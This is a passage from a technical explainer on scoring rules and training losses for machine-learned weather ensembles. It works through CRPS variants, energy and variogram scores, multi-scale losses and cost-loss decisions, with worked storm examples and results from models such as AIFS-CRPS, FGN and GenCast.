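For the storm of strength 10 that is equally likely to fill either of two cells, a single forecast has an expected CRPS of 10 summed over both cells, whether it is sharp or blurred. An ensemble that gives each cell an even chance of the full storm has a total of 5. In each cell, its average distance from the truth is 5, and subtracting the credit of 2.5 for spread leaves 2.5.

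| Forecast | Expected CRPS, two cells | Expected CRPS, four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Full storm in one cell | 10 | 15 |
| Average strength in every cell | 10 | 15 |
| No storm | 10 | 10 |
| Correct distribution | 5 | 7.5 |

If the forecast gives a cell a probability $q$ of having the storm, and the true probability is $p$, the expected CRPS for that cell is

$$10\left[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\right]$$

This has the same form as the expected squared error of a single forecast, which is an unavoidable variance plus a squared deviation, but here the deviation is in the storm's probability, not its strength. Uncertainty about the location lowers the share of members that have a storm in a given cell but leaves each storm at full strength. The formula applies to each cell separately, so it cannot ensure that a member has exactly one storm.

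### Correcting for small ensembles

Each extra member adds to the cost of training, so developers often use only two. The ordinary CRPS is biased for such small ensembles. Its double sum includes every member's distance from itself, which is always zero, and this dilutes the credit for spread. The fair CRPS leaves those pairs out of the average:

$$\text{fCRPS}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}|x_j-x_k|$$

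In the four-cell example, training without the correction would make the network forecast a blank map again. If the network draws two members independently from the correct distribution, its expected score under the ordinary CRPS is 11.25. Leaving the storm out of both members gives a lower, and therefore better, score of 10.

| Training score, two members | Correct distribution | No storm | Best storm probability per cell |
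|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CRPS | 11.25 | 10 | 0% |
| Fair CRPS | 7.5 | 10 | 25% |
| Almost fair CRPS, $\alpha=0.95$ | 7.69 | 10 | 24.4% |

With two members, the fair CRPS is zero if the truth lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the truth to the nearer member. A network could therefore score zero by always making one member far too high and the other far too low. This fails if each member comes from its own random noise, because both members then often land on the same side of the truth.

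The fair CRPS still has a weakness, which Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, call a degeneracy. If all members except one equal the truth, the last can take any value without changing the score. For a true temperature of 15 degrees, members at 15 and 15 score zero, and so do members at 15 and 40. Neural networks often train with numbers rounded to 16 bits or fewer, which can make this more likely. The remedy is to mix in a little of the ordinary score:

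$$\text{afCRPS}_\alpha=\alpha\,\text{fCRPS}+(1-\alpha)\,\text{CRPS}$$

Lang and colleagues named this the almost fair CRPS and set $\alpha$ to 0.95. The stray member at 40 degrees now adds about 0.31 to the score, enough for the network to learn which way to move it. However, the best storm probability in the four-cell example falls slightly, from 25% to 24.4%.

### Turning noise into weather

AIFS-CRPS, the model that became AIFS ENS, has an encoder, a processor and a decoder, like its deterministic predecessor. During training, ECMWF runs several copies of the network from the same ERA5 state, all with the same parameters, but gives each copy different random numbers at every point of the processor's internal grid. A small network converts these numbers into adjustments to the processor's normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them. The copies therefore produce different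 forecasts, and the loss compares them with the one state that occurred.

Google DeepMind's functional generative network (FGN) also puts noise into its normalisation layers. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) report that each forecast step uses only 32 random numbers, shared across the whole globe. They trained four such networks from different random starting parameters and drew an equal number of ensemble members from each. The noise represents randomness in the weather, and the differences between the networks represent uncertainty about the model itself.

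| | AIFS-CRPS, 30 km version | FGN |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Almost fair CRPS | Fair CRPS |
| Members in training | 2 | 2 |
| Noise at each step | Separate numbers at each internal grid point | 32 numbers shared by the globe |
| Separately trained networks | 1 | 4 |
| Parameters per network | 229 million | About 180 million |
| Longest training rollout | 72 hours | 48 hours |

Sharing the noise helps keep a member consistent from place to place. In the two-cell example, a single random number could put the storm in the left cell when negative and in the right cell when positive. If each cell had its own random number, the network would have to coordinate them to avoid producing two storms or none. FGN's 32 random numbers have to account for all the variation across 87 million output values. Alet and colleagues speculate that, under this constraint, the easiest way to get every point's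 distribution right is to learn how the points vary together, though they acknowledge that nothing guarantees this.

### How the ensembles performed

Lang and colleagues compared 50-member forecasts from AIFS-CRPS with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from February to September 2024. AIFS-CRPS was better for most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere, typically by 5–20%, even in a version with a grid spacing of about one degree. It did worse at 100 hectopascals and higher up, where the training loss gave errors little weight. In the mid-latitudes, the spread among members was often too large for the error of their average. The researchers think this is because they started AIFS-CRPS from the physics-based ensemble's initial states, which contain extra disturbances to increase that ensemble's spread.

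AIFS-CRPS also kept its fine detail for the whole forecast, while the version of AIFS trained on squared error lost more of it each day. The two versions are closely related, so this is better evidence about the training method than a comparison of unrelated models. In early tests of the new loss, however, smooth fields such as the height of the 500-hectopascal level gained too much fine-scale variability, and by 300 hours their contours had become wiggly.

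Lang and colleagues traced this to AIFS computing each forecast as a change added to the current state. To move a weather feature, the network has to cancel it exactly at its old position, and any remnant carries over into the next step. They reduced the problem by adding the change to a smoothed copy of the current state, with detail finer than about 2.5 degrees removed, so the network has to generate that detail from scratch at each step.

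Sharp ensemble members can still underestimate extreme rain in operational forecasts. During Storm Hans in April 2025, up to 446 mm of rain fell in 24 hours in the southern Alps. ECMWF reports that its neural ensemble, AIFS ENS, and its physics-based ensemble both gave early warning of a possible extreme event, but AIFS ENS underestimated the rain more. Its coarser grid, about 30 km compared with 9 km, is a likely reason. Two weeks later, AIFS ENS predicted a French heatwave more accurately than the physics-based ensemble.

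Alet and colleagues tested FGN against GenCast on forecasts for 2023, with 56 members each. FGN had a lower CRPS for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, level and lead time, by 6.5% on average. It also scored better on averages and maxima over areas between 120 and 3,828 km wide, which depend on how neighbouring points vary together. FGN's larger size does not explain its whole advantage, since a version with a single smaller network and no rollout training still beat GenCast on almost every measure.

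Some FGN forecasts contain faint honeycomb patterns that follow the model's internal mesh. Alet and colleagues suggest that using 32 random numbers may constrain the forecasts slightly too much and force false correlations between nearby points. They also had to replace one of the four networks during development because it produced unstable forecasts, a fault that was visible in the power spectra.

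### Cyclone forecasts

Google DeepMind's cyclone model extends FGN, which is also the basis of the company's global model, WeatherNext 2. Google DeepMind says it trained the cyclone model on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and on IBTrACS, an international archive of nearly 5,000 past storms. The model therefore predicts each cyclone's track, intensity and wind structure directly, whereas in the original FGN test a separate program found the cyclones in the forecast maps. FGN's loss is the fair CRPS, so the cyclone model was presumably trained with it too.

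In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as other leading models' two-day forecasts. According to Hugging Face's *weathernext-cyclones*, each year had a separate version trained only on data from earlier years, so the test was fair in at least that respect.

The 2026 hurricane season tested Google DeepMind's model in real time. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry reported verification figures up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model had lower track errors than every other publicly available model, and its five-day track errors were up to 30% lower than the US National Hurricane Center's. For intensity, it was about level with the center's official forecast, and HCCA, which combines several models and corrects their biases, did best. Lowry's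 *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reported preliminary figures from mid-October that still showed Google DeepMind ahead of the official forecast on track.

Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida, in early October. Conventional models at first predicted it would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, according to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. Three days before landfall, Google DeepMind's forecasts had the timing right to within a few hours, while the European and American physics-based ensembles put landfall at least a day too late and too far west.

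Several things complicate the comparison with human forecasters. The National Hurricane Center has used the Google DeepMind model in its forecasts since 2025, so its forecasts are not independent of the model. The center also changes its forecasts gradually, at some loss of accuracy, because evacuations are hard to plan around a forecast that keeps jumping. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, the model had the lowest track errors, but its forecasts at first shifted much more erratically than the official one. James Franklin, who compiled the season's figures, and Wallace Hogsett, whose company analysed Isaias, both co-wrote Google DeepMind's paper on the model.

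The record is also weak evidence about the CRPS on its own, because ECMWF trained AIFS ENS on it too, with very different results for intensity. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent tendency among AI models to make cyclones too weak. Lowry reports that ECMWF's AI model had been less accurate than simple climatology at forecasting intensity. A correction that ECMWF introduced in August cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms, but so far it applies only to the deterministic model.

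The training data are a likely reason for the difference. Gridded analyses understate the strongest winds, and Google DeepMind's model also learned from records of the storms' actual intensity.

### How squared error can produce sharp samples

GenCast reaches sharp forecasts by another route. Alet and colleagues call it the first neural model to clearly outperform ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Like the diffusion version of HRRRCast, it learns to remove noise from weather maps by minimising squared error. In its basic form, the loss is

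$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda(\sigma)\,\lVert D(x+\sigma n,\sigma,X)-x\rVert^2\right]$$

where $x$ is the weather that really occurred, $n$ is random noise of strength $\sigma$, $D$ is the network, $X$ is the starting state and $\lambda(\sigma)$ sets the weight for each noise level. The best output is still a conditional mean, but it is now the mean of the futures that fit both the starting state and the noisy map:

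$$D^*=\mathbb{E}[x\mid x+\sigma n,\,X]$$

In the two-cell example, let the noisy values be $a$ in the left cell and $b$ in the right. Bayes' rule then gives the best estimate of the storm's strength in the left cell as

$$\frac{10}{1+e^{-10(a-b)/\sigma^2}}$$

and the right cell gets the remainder. The table shows the result when the left value is higher by 4.

| Noise strength $\sigma$ | Best estimate, left cell | Best estimate, right cell |
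|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

A difference of 4 gives almost no information about the storm's position when the noise is heavy, so the best estimate is still the pair of half-strength storms. When the noise is light, the same difference is enough to determine the position.

When the model makes a forecast, it moves the map only part of the way towards each estimate before estimating again with less noise. If one cell's value is slightly higher by chance, the next estimate places more of the storm in that cell, and by the end the cell contains the full storm. With ideal estimates and small enough steps, each cell receives the storm in half of the samples.

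Changing what the network predicts can therefore matter as much as replacing the loss. Diffusion models are slow because the network has to run many times for each forecast step. FGN runs only once per step, and Alet and colleagues found that it generates a 15-day forecast eight times faster than GenCast, despite being larger and taking twice as many time steps. ECMWF adds that a model trained on the CRPS can more easily learn over several forecast steps at once, and that AIFS-CRPS was more accurate than diffusion models in its tests.

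### Noise at fine scales

Sharp detail may not be realistic. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* describes a 2026 test by Hisu Kim, Jin-Ho Yoon and colleagues at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea. They ran GenCast for the whole of 2021 and compared the kinetic energy of its winds at 300 hectopascals, near the height of the jet stream, with that in ECMWF's physics-based forecasts.

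At the scale of large weather systems, the differences between GenCast's ensemble members grew much as theory predicts for the real atmosphere. Below about 400 km, the energy spectrum flattened like that of random noise. GenCast gained energy at the smallest scales as lead time increased, whereas the physics-based models lost it.

The researchers then split the wind into a rotating part, which swirls around highs and lows, and a diverging part, which flows into or out of a region. The two parts normally differ in strength at these scales, but in GenCast's forecasts they became equal, as they would in pure noise. On maps of how sharply the energy changed from place to place, GenCast's forecasts looked grainy where the physics-based forecasts had thin, clear edges along the jet stream.

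Kim suspects that some of the noise from which GenCast builds its forecasts remains in the finished maps. Garg and colleagues found excess fine-scale power in Atlas, another diffusion model, which supports this idea. But Kim and colleagues found the same flat spectrum in AIFS ENS, which is not a diffusion model, so leftover diffusion noise cannot be the whole explanation.

AIFS ENS receives separate random numbers at each internal grid point, and Alet and colleagues note that such noise adds variation at fine scales. FGN avoids this by using shared noise. Training the same network with the same loss under each noise design would show how much of the fine-scale texture comes from the noise. The CRPS at each grid point penalises this texture only weakly, because fine scales contain only a small part of the wind's total energy.

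## Scoring whole patterns instead of separate points

An ensemble can have the right probabilities at every grid point and still contain impossible weather patterns. The CRPS does not penalise this because it scores only marginal distributions, the probabilities at each place taken alone. Forecasting the total rain over a river basin, or the combined output of wind farms along a coast, requires the joint distribution, which gives the probabilities of whole patterns. Statisticians have devised scores for joint distributions, but the best-known one becomes insensitive on large maps. ECMWF's operational AI ensemble instead uses a loss that applies the CRPS separately at several spatial scales.

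### The same CRPS for different patterns

Take again the storm of strength 10 that is equally likely to fill either of two cells. In the correct ensemble, half the members have the storm on the left and half have it on the right. Now suppose a second ensemble has storms in both cells in half its members and no storm in the others. None of its members could come true, but each cell still has an even chance of a storm, so the total CRPS is 5 for both ensembles.

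Likewise, shuffling the members' values separately at every grid point in a global forecast would destroy the weather patterns but leave the CRPS unchanged.

Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) demonstrated this with sine waves in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*. They generated target waves of one wavelength, with crests in random positions, and forecast ensembles of eight waves, whose wavelength they varied. At any single point, a sine wave with a random position has the same distribution of values whatever its wavelength. The average CRPS over 4,000 trials was therefore the same for every forecast wavelength, including the correct one.

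### The energy score and the variogram score

The energy score extends the CRPS from single values to whole maps. It replaces the absolute difference between two values with the Euclidean distance between two maps, the square root of the summed squared differences:

$$\text{ES}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_j\lVert x_j-y\rVert-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_j\sum_k\lVert x_j-x_k\rVert$$

Here $x_j$ is one of the $M$ members and $y$ is the map of what happened. The score is strictly proper, so only the true joint distribution minimises its expected value.

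In the two-cell example, each member of the correct ensemble either matches the outcome or puts the storm in the wrong cell, at a distance of $\sqrt{200}\approx14.1$ from the outcome. The average distance from the outcome is 7.07, and subtracting half the average distance between members gives a score of 3.54. Every member of the both-or-neither ensemble is wrong in exactly one cell, at a distance of 10. Its members are as far apart on average as those of the correct ensemble, so its score is 10 − 3.54 = 6.46.

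Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score in 2015, in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*. It compares the differences between pairs of places:

$$\text{VS}=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\left(|y_i-y_j|^p-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m|x_{m,i}-x_{m,j}|^p\right)^2$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ set the importance of each pair, and the exponent $p$ is often 0.5. The two cells always differ by 10 in both reality and the correct ensemble, so the correct ensemble's score is 0. They never differ in the both-or-neither ensemble, so its score is $(\sqrt{10}-0)^2=10$.

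| Ensemble | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One storm, in either cell | 5 | 3.54 | 0 |
| Each cell independent of the other | 5 | 4.27 | 2.5 |
| Storms in both cells or neither | 5 | 6.46 | 10 |

The variogram score misses some errors too. It ignores which cell is higher, so an ensemble that always puts the storm on the left also scores 0. Adding the same amount to both cells doesn't change the score. A training loss would therefore have to combine the variogram score with a score for the values themselves.

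The same problem occurs with wind at a single location. Suppose a wind of 10 metres per second is equally likely to blow from the west or from the south. Models predict its eastward and northward components, which are 10 and 0 for the west wind, and 0 and 10 for the south wind. An ensemble that pairs them wrongly forecasts either calm or a south-westerly wind of 14 metres per second, but the CRPS of each component is as good as it would be with the correct pairing.

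Shah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score the two wind components together in *Vernier* to avoid this kind of error. Vernier refines HRRR's 3 km forecasts to a 100 m grid, and its training loss includes the energy score of the wind vector. The loss also includes the CRPS of wind speed, because the energy score constrains speed only indirectly. Removing the speed term made the speed forecasts slightly worse.

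### Why the energy score weakens on large maps

A wind vector has two components, whereas a weather map can have a million values. Suppose the map contains $n$ storms, each equally likely to fill either cell of its own pair. In the wrong ensemble, each pair again has storms in both cells or neither, independently of the other pairs.

| Number of storms | Energy score, correct ensemble | Energy score, wrong ensemble | Difference |
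|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.54 | 6.46 | 83% |
| 10 | 15.59 | 16.04 | 2.9% |
| 100 | 49.94 | 50.06 | 0.25% |

Every storm in the wrong ensemble has the wrong pattern, yet with 100 storms the ensemble's score is almost perfect. Each pair of cells adds 100 to the squared distance between a wrong member and the truth. For a correct member, each pair adds either 0 or 200, which is also 100 on average. Over many pairs, the total is close to $100n$ in both cases. The average squared distance depends only on the marginal distributions, and the pattern affects only how much it varies around that average.

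With 100 storms, the gap between the two scores is 0.13, while the distance between two randomly drawn maps varies by about 5. So small a gap would be hard to detect when training a network on two members at a time. Patterns that span the whole map would be easier to detect, because their errors don't average out in this way.

Simulation studies disagree about how serious the weakness is. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) measured how clearly each score separated competing models. The energy score averaged 1.23 on this measure, against 2.79 for the variogram score with an exponent of 0.5. An exponent of 2 raised the variogram score's average to 78.13 but also produced some wrong rankings. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) used a significance test instead, and the energy score did best in all of that paper's simulations. Both findings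 can be right, because a small difference in score can be statistically significant if it varies little from case to case.

However, *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) found that scores generally got worse at detecting errors with more variables and better with more forecast samples. In one test, the chance of detecting the error reached only about 20%, even with at least 8,192 samples or no more than 32 variables.

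Computing the energy score over small areas reduces the dilution. *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization* (2021) did this on a coarse global grid of 32 by 64 points and added the energy score of the whole map to keep the loss strictly proper. These patch-based scores gave the best results in its weather experiments. The variogram score also has to be computed locally in practice, because a quarter-degree grid has about 540 billion pairs of points.

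### Applying the CRPS at several scales

ECMWF's multi-scale loss keeps the CRPS but changes the maps it compares. Smoothing a map gives its coarse part, and subtracting the smoothed map from the original gives the fine part. With several smoothing operators $D_1,\dots,D_{n-1}$, from strongest to weakest, a map $x$ splits into

$$x_{(1)}=D_1x,\qquad x_{(i)}=D_ix-D_{i-1}x,\qquad x_{(n)}=x-D_{n-1}x$$

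The loss is the weighted sum of the CRPS for each part:

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\zeta_i\;\text{CRPS}\left(x_{(i)},\,y_{(i)}\right)$$

where $\zeta_i$ is the weight for scale $i$ and the CRPS is averaged over the grid. Each comparison is still pixel-wise. But a point on a smoothed map combines many neighbouring values, so its distribution depends on how those values vary together.

Suppose smoothing replaces both values in the two-cell example with their average. The average is always 5 in reality and in the correct ensemble, but 0 or 10 in the both-or-neither ensemble. Adding the scores for the average and the remainder gives 5 for the correct ensemble and 15 for the wrong one. The ratio stays at three to one with 100 storms because the loss adds local scores instead of calculating one distance for the whole map.

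Lang and colleagues tested a two-scale loss in AIFS-CRPS on a roughly quarter-degree grid. They smoothed over roughly 250 km and weighted the two scales equally. They first trained the network on single six-hour steps with the ordinary loss, then used the two-scale loss for the later stages. They trained a comparison network with the ordinary loss throughout.

In eight-member forecasts for every day of 2019, the two networks had almost identical CRPS. With the ordinary loss, smooth fields again had wiggly contours and too much fine detail. The two-scale loss brought them much closer to ERA5 with little extra computation, although they still differed from it at the finest scales. The CRPS could not have reflected much of this improvement, because the researchers calculated it after interpolating the forecasts to a 1.5-degree grid.

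The loss still leaves some patterns unconstrained. Smoothing over 250 km gives the network little information about whether storms 2,000 km apart tend to occur together.

Fine grids make pattern errors more visible. Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues (2025), in *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid*, trained an ensemble model with 2.5 km spacing over the Nordic countries and 31 km elsewhere. When trained with the pointwise CRPS alone, the model produced spatially incoherent fields. The researchers then added a CRPS of the Fourier coefficients over the Nordic area, which penalises errors in both the strength and the position of each wave. They compared the two versions only visually, and the one without the spectral term had less training, which could explain some of its incoherence. The model with the spectral term had a 13% lower CRPS for two-metre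 temperature than the region's physics-based ensemble. It captured the location and structure of the strong winds in Storm Dave but underestimated their peak.

### Fifteen training runs at ECMWF

In *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (July 2026) examined whether the choice of score matters for a global model. They trained versions of AIFS-CRPS on a one-degree grid, scoring each weather variable separately.

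Three runs compared forecast skill. One used the almost fair CRPS and another the energy score of the whole globe. The third used a graph energy score, which treats each grid point and its 16 nearest neighbours as one small map:

$$\lVert d\rVert_n=\Big(\sum_{j\in N[n]}a_{nj}\,d_j^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

Here $N[n]$ is the neighbourhood of point $n$, $d_j$ is the difference between two maps at point $j$, and the weights $a_{nj}$ are equal and sum to one. This local distance replaces the global one in the energy score, and the loss averages the result over all points. Different joint distributions can give the same local scores if they differ only in how distant places vary together. Lang and colleagues therefore added the global energy score with a weight of 0.1, which makes the combined loss strictly proper.

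In eight-member forecasts for 2022, the three networks had very similar CRPS outside the tropics. In the tropics, the network trained on the graph energy score did somewhat better than the others, and the one trained on the global energy score did somewhat worse. Scoring the forecasts with either energy score instead of the CRPS led to the same conclusions. Neither training on the CRPS nor training on whole maps therefore gave a general advantage in skill.

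The other twelve runs used a smaller network and shorter training, and tested how each loss affected detail. Two used the ordinary CRPS and the global energy score. Six split the maps into five ranges of scale, using smoothing widths of about 100, 200, 400 and 800 km, and four added a spectral term to the CRPS. Several of the losses included one of these scores:

| Score | What it compares | What it ignores |
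|---|---|---|
| Graph variogram | Size of the differences between neighbours | Which neighbour is higher |
| Edge CRPS | Each difference between neighbours, with its sign | How the differences combine |
| Spectral energy | Strength and position of each wave | How the waves combine |
| Spectral magnitude CRPS | Strength of each wave | Position of the waves |

The researchers took the changes since the start of each forecast and compared their power spectra with those in ERA5. The ordinary CRPS and the global energy score both controlled fine-scale variability poorly, as expected from the calculation with many storms. All the losses that took account of scale did better. The differences among them were fairly small, with the edge CRPS and the spectral magnitude CRPS slightly ahead for most variables.

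Weighting mattered at least as much as the type of score. Adding an unweighted spectral term helped less than splitting the maps into weighted scales, but the two methods produced very similar spectra once the spectral terms also had weights for different ranges of wavelengths. The weights accounted for the especially weak fine-scale variations in pressure and geopotential.

The weights were rough estimates from the data, and only the spectral losses were tested both with and without them. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the multi-scale losses' benefit came from splitting the maps and how much from weighting the parts. Larger networks or longer training might also have narrowed the gap between the ordinary CRPS and the other losses.

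### Skilful sea-level forecasts with the wrong pattern

A forecast can score well at every location and still have a serious error in the pattern across locations. In *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, Howard and Barnes (2026) trained a diffusion model to forecast weekly sea level at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, from Maine to Florida. The training data covered 1993 to 2018, and they tested 500-member forecasts for 2022 to 2025, between 2 and 12 weeks ahead. Their benchmark was an ensemble of sea levels drawn at random from the same calendar week in the training years.

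At every station and lead time, the model had a better CRPS than historical draws, which were sea levels from randomly chosen years. Its energy score was better at short lead times and about equal at long ones. But its variogram score was worse at every lead time, so differences between stations were less realistic in its forecasts than in the historical draws.

Howard and Barnes then shuffled the members separately at each station. This barely changed the energy score but made the variogram score much worse. The model had therefore learned something about how the stations vary together, though not accurately enough to beat the historical draws.

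The largest error was for Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, whose sea levels have a correlation of 0.98. When the correlation is that high, the typical difference between two equally variable stations is only a fifth of the variation at either one, so even small errors in that difference are heavily penalised. The variogram score also depends on the spread at each station, so a poor score doesn't by itself prove that the correlations are wrong.

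Howard and Barnes tested whether more data would help using Lorenz-96, a chaotic system of 40 variables arranged in a circle, often used as a toy atmosphere. They trained diffusion models on the equivalent of 0.7 to 170 years of data, up to twice the length of the ERA5 record. At the equivalent of five days ahead, both scores improved with more data, but variogram skill always lagged behind CRPS skill. At ten days, CRPS skill kept growing while variogram skill stayed near zero. A linear regression showed the same pattern, so the gap isn't specific to neural networks.

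A gap between two scores could just mean that patterns are harder to predict than single values. Howard and Barnes addressed this at five days by running the true Lorenz-96 equations from slightly disturbed starting states.

| Ensemble, five days ahead | Variogram skill divided by CRPS skill |
|---|---|
| True equations, very small disturbances | 1.02 |
| True equations, same spread as the diffusion model | 0.91 |
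| Diffusion model | 0.75 |
| Deterministic neural network, disturbed starting states | 0.42–0.58 |

The comparison at equal spread is the best evidence that the learned models have a problem of their own. It is weaker evidence for physics-based forecasting in general, because no weather service has the exact equations of the atmosphere at every scale.

Neither experiment included a global weather model. The sea-level network was trained on 26 years of weekly data and predicted weeks or months ahead, when little is predictable. Global weather models are trained on hourly or six-hourly maps, and most of their skill is in the first ten days. The diffusion model was also trained on all eight stations together, so a pointwise training loss can't explain its errors. The warning about evaluation still applies to global models, because a good CRPS and a good energy score did not reveal the problem.

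Howard and Barnes cite some related evidence from a 2025 study in which researchers used AI weather models to combine forecasts with new observations. Errors in how the models related different places grew large enough to make the forecasts unstable.

### Can the network supply the pattern?

Google DeepMind's FGN is the main evidence that pointwise training can be enough. Alet and colleagues acknowledge that a separate model for each location could minimise every CRPS without producing coherent weather. Using the same random numbers at every location helps FGN avoid this. FGN's CRPS was 8.7% lower than GenCast's for area averages, 7.5% lower for area maxima and 6.5% lower at single points. FGN was also 4.8% better for wind speed calculated from the two components. An ensemble with badly wrong patterns would be unlikely to do so well, although a more accurate ensemble mean would also improve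 these figures, and beating GenCast doesn't show that the patterns are correct.

Sharing the random numbers doesn't guarantee this result. In the two-cell example, the network could use a shared random number to put the storm in either the left or the right cell, but it could also use it to produce storms in both cells or neither. The CRPS is the same either way, so whether the network learns the realistic solution depends on its design and the course of training.

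STIPP, a model that corrects and fills in forecasts for 122 weather stations in the French Alps, shows that they don't always do so. Like FGN, it draws 32 random numbers for each member. In *STIPP*, Landry, Gouttevin and colleagues (2026) trained one version of the model on the CRPS at each hour and another on the energy score of the whole 42-hour series at each station. The table gives both versions' scores for 2024, with the variogram score calculated over groups of neighbouring stations. Lower scores are better.

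| Quantity | CRPS, trained on CRPS | CRPS, trained on energy score | Variogram score, trained on CRPS | Variogram score, trained on energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Humidity | 4.75 | 4.74 | 1.54 | 1.51 |
| Wind | 0.62 | 0.63 | 2.47 | 2.33 |
| Precipitation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.07 | 2.03 |

Training on the energy score instead of the CRPS hardly changes the CRPS, but it improves the variogram score for wind by about 6%. The contrast is clearer in a precipitation forecast for Zermatt. The members of the CRPS version were smooth curves stacked in order, as if each represented a fixed percentile. Such an ensemble can have the right distribution at every hour, but its members don't resemble real rain, which comes in bursts. The energy-score version had more varied and realistic sequences, although they still changed too little from hour to hour, especially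 for wind and rain.

Landry and colleagues suggest that FGN and AIFS-CRPS avoid this because they forecast step by step. Each step starts from a complete weather map, which limits what can plausibly follow. STIPP, by contrast, produces all 42 hours at once and depends more on its loss for structure. They also doubt that the energy score would work as well on much larger forecasts, because it weakens on large maps.

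How the noise enters the network probably matters too. Nordhagen and colleagues' incoherent version received separate random numbers at each point of its internal mesh. Vernier shares 64 random numbers across each area it forecasts, and its members stay coherent even though its loss compares them with one weather station at a time. Shah and colleagues compared Vernier with ConvCNP, a neural network whose members were noisy. Vernier's CRPS for temperature was only 5% lower, but the correlation between forecast and observed differences between stations less than 3 km apart averaged 0.45 for Vernier's members and 0.17 for ConvCNP's.

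## Objectives built from users' decisions

A loss could measure how much people's decisions cost them when they rely on a forecast, instead of how closely the forecast matches the weather. This can work for one user with known costs, but users differ, and a forecast tuned for one can mislead another. Developers have mostly tried less direct methods, such as giving severe weather more weight, predicting the quantities people act on, and tuning a model towards chosen scores. Reliable probabilities are usually more useful when many people share a forecast, because each user can apply their own costs to them.

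### When to protect

The cost-loss model describes a user who can pay a cost $C$ to avoid a loss $L$. If the damaging event has probability $p$, protecting costs $C$ and doing nothing costs $pL$ on average. The user should therefore protect when

$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

The model puts a number on what Murphy called a forecast's value.

Suppose a town occupies one of the two cells in the earlier example, where a storm of strength 10 is equally likely to fill either cell. Protection costs 1 and prevents damage of 10, so the town should act when the chance of a storm is above 10%. If it acts only when the forecast map shows a strength of at least 8, the blurred forecast of 5 never triggers a warning and the expected loss is 5, compared with a cost of 1 if it acts on the 50% probability.

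A factory in the same cell would also lose 10, but protecting it means halting production, which costs 6. So it should act only when the chance is above 60%.

| Forecast | Town's expected expense | Factory's expected expense |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred map, strength 5 in both cells | 5 | 5 |
| Full storm in one cell, chosen at random | 3 | 5.5 |
| 50% probability | 1 | 5 |
| Perfect forecast | 0.5 | 3 |

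The sharp map helps the town, which at least protects itself half the time. The factory would do better to ignore it.

The town could also keep the blurred map and lower its trigger to a strength of 1, which corresponds to a 10% chance of the full storm. This works only if every storm has a strength of 10. Otherwise, an average of 5 could mean either a 50% chance of a storm of strength 10 or the certainty of a harmless storm of strength 5.

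Relative economic value is the saving from a forecast divided by the saving from a perfect one, both measured against the losses of a user who knows only the event's long-term frequency. Suppose the two-cell storm threatens on one day in ten and there is no danger on the others. The town is hit on 5% of days, so without forecasts it never protects itself and loses 0.5 a day on average. Perfect forecasts would reduce this to 0.05, and probability forecasts to 0.1. The value of the probability forecasts is (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.05), or 89%. The sharp map's value is 44% and the blurred map's is zero.

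Training a network directly on the town's expenses is difficult because they change only when the forecast probability crosses 10%. Yes-or-no scores pose the same problem.

### Giving severe weather more weight

A simpler method is to multiply the squared error by a weight that grows with the intensity of the weather. Sunil, Rashid and colleagues (2026) did this in *Physics-Based Deep Spatiotemporal Hyperlocal Radar Nowcasting with a Multi-Variable U-Net*, for a model that predicts storms around Mumbai up to 90 minutes ahead. The weight is 1 where the observed radar reflectivity is below 15 dBZ and rises in steps to 2.5 at 35 dBZ and above.

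Developers weight the loss because severe weather is rare. More than 90% of HRRRCast's training samples are low-intensity cases, so ordinary squared error mostly reflects those. HRRRCast's maximum weight of 3 is moderate, and Carpenter and colleagues note that some nowcasting systems use weights of up to 800.

The storm example shows what these numbers imply. If storms have weight $w$ and other outcomes have weight 1, the single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is

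$$\frac{10\,wp}{wp+1-p}$$

| Weight on storms | Forecast at a 50% chance | Chance at which the forecast reaches 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 80% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 57% |
| 36 | 9.7 | 10% |
| 800 | 9.99 | 0.5% |

A weight of 36 suits the town, because the map then reaches the warning level when the chance of a storm reaches 10%. A weight of 3 nearly suits the factory. The weight therefore contains a hidden assumption about the user's costs, even if the developers chose it only to improve a score. The weight also affects how realistic the map is. At 36, the map shows an almost full storm in both cells, although a storm can occur in only one of them.

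### The forecaster's dilemma

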